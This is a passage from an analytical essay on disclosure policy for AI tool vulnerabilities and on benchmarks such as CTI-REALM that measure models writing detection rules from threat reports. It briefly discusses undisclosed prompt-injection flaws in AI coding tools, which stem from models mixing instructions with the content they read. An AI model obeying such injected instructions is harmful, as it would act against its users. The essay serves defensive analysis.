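Without a CVE, automated scanners don't flag the old versions of these tools, and security teams have nothing to track. Someone who deliberately stays on an old version, as many companies do to avoid surprises, might never learn of the danger. The lack of CVEs didn't keep the flaws secret either, because Guan published his findings. An attacker who followed his work could know more than a user who relied on official notices.

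A two-sentence notice, with no description of the attack, would have been enough for users to restrict what the tools could reach or stop using them on sensitive projects. The vendors may have thought a notice would do little good, because the weakness comes from the way language models mix instructions with the material they read, and companies can only partly fix it. The article doesn't report any thefts through these flaws, so the known harm is that users lost the chance to protect themselves.

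### Do models help defenders use reports too?

If models help defenders as much as attackers, publishers have less reason to publish less. Defenders could gain a lot, because most reports never become running detections. Researchers are building systems to write these detections automatically. *From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (2026) describes AutoSigma, which matches a report to existing detection rules, fills in a suitable template and has a language model check the result.

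The most useful measurements come from *CTI-REALM*, by a Microsoft team (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026). The team carried out attacks on its own machines, based on 37 public reports and detection references, and recorded the traces. It then asked AI agents to write rules that would find each attack in those traces. It tested 16 model versions on 50 tasks. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.637 out of 1 overall and earned about 57% of the available marks for detection quality.

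Chakraborty and colleagues also tested models without the reports, which researchers seldom do when studying attackers. On a set of 25 tasks, the overall scores of five leading models fell by between 0.08 and 0.15. This is weaker evidence that reports help defenders who use models than it first appears, because the score includes marks for finding the right report, which made up to 0.125 of each fall automatic. The quality of the detections fell by only 0.01 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, and with so few tasks, differences of that size could be due to chance. The researchers' conclusion that reports are "essential for producing high-quality detections" is therefore too strong.

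The most likely reason for the small effect is that the agents already had a summary. In the examples Chakraborty and colleagues print, a sentence or two in the task describes the behaviour to look for. A model that writes exploits also often needs only a couple of dozen words about the flaw. If this pattern holds more widely, shortening a report would only slightly hinder attackers who use models, but it would also do very little harm to defenders who use them, as long as the short version still said what to look for.

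The test doesn't show what would happen if nobody published even the summary, because a real security team can't ask for a rule about behaviour it has never heard of. It is also more informative about simple attacks than complicated ones. Across all the models, scores averaged 0.585 on Linux machines, where many of the attacks had a single step, but 0.282 on multi-step attacks in cloud systems. The long reports that analysts work hardest on usually describe multi-step attacks, so the defenders' models seem weakest on the attacks where the reports could help most.

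Attackers and defenders also need different things from a model. An attacker can try an exploit on many targets and needs it to work on only one. A detection rule has to run every day on an organisation's own network without producing more false alarms than its staff can handle, but the *CTI-REALM* tests used only one to three days of records. To compare the gains fairly, researchers would have to track whether organisations that use models to turn reports into detections catch intruders sooner than similar organisations that don't.
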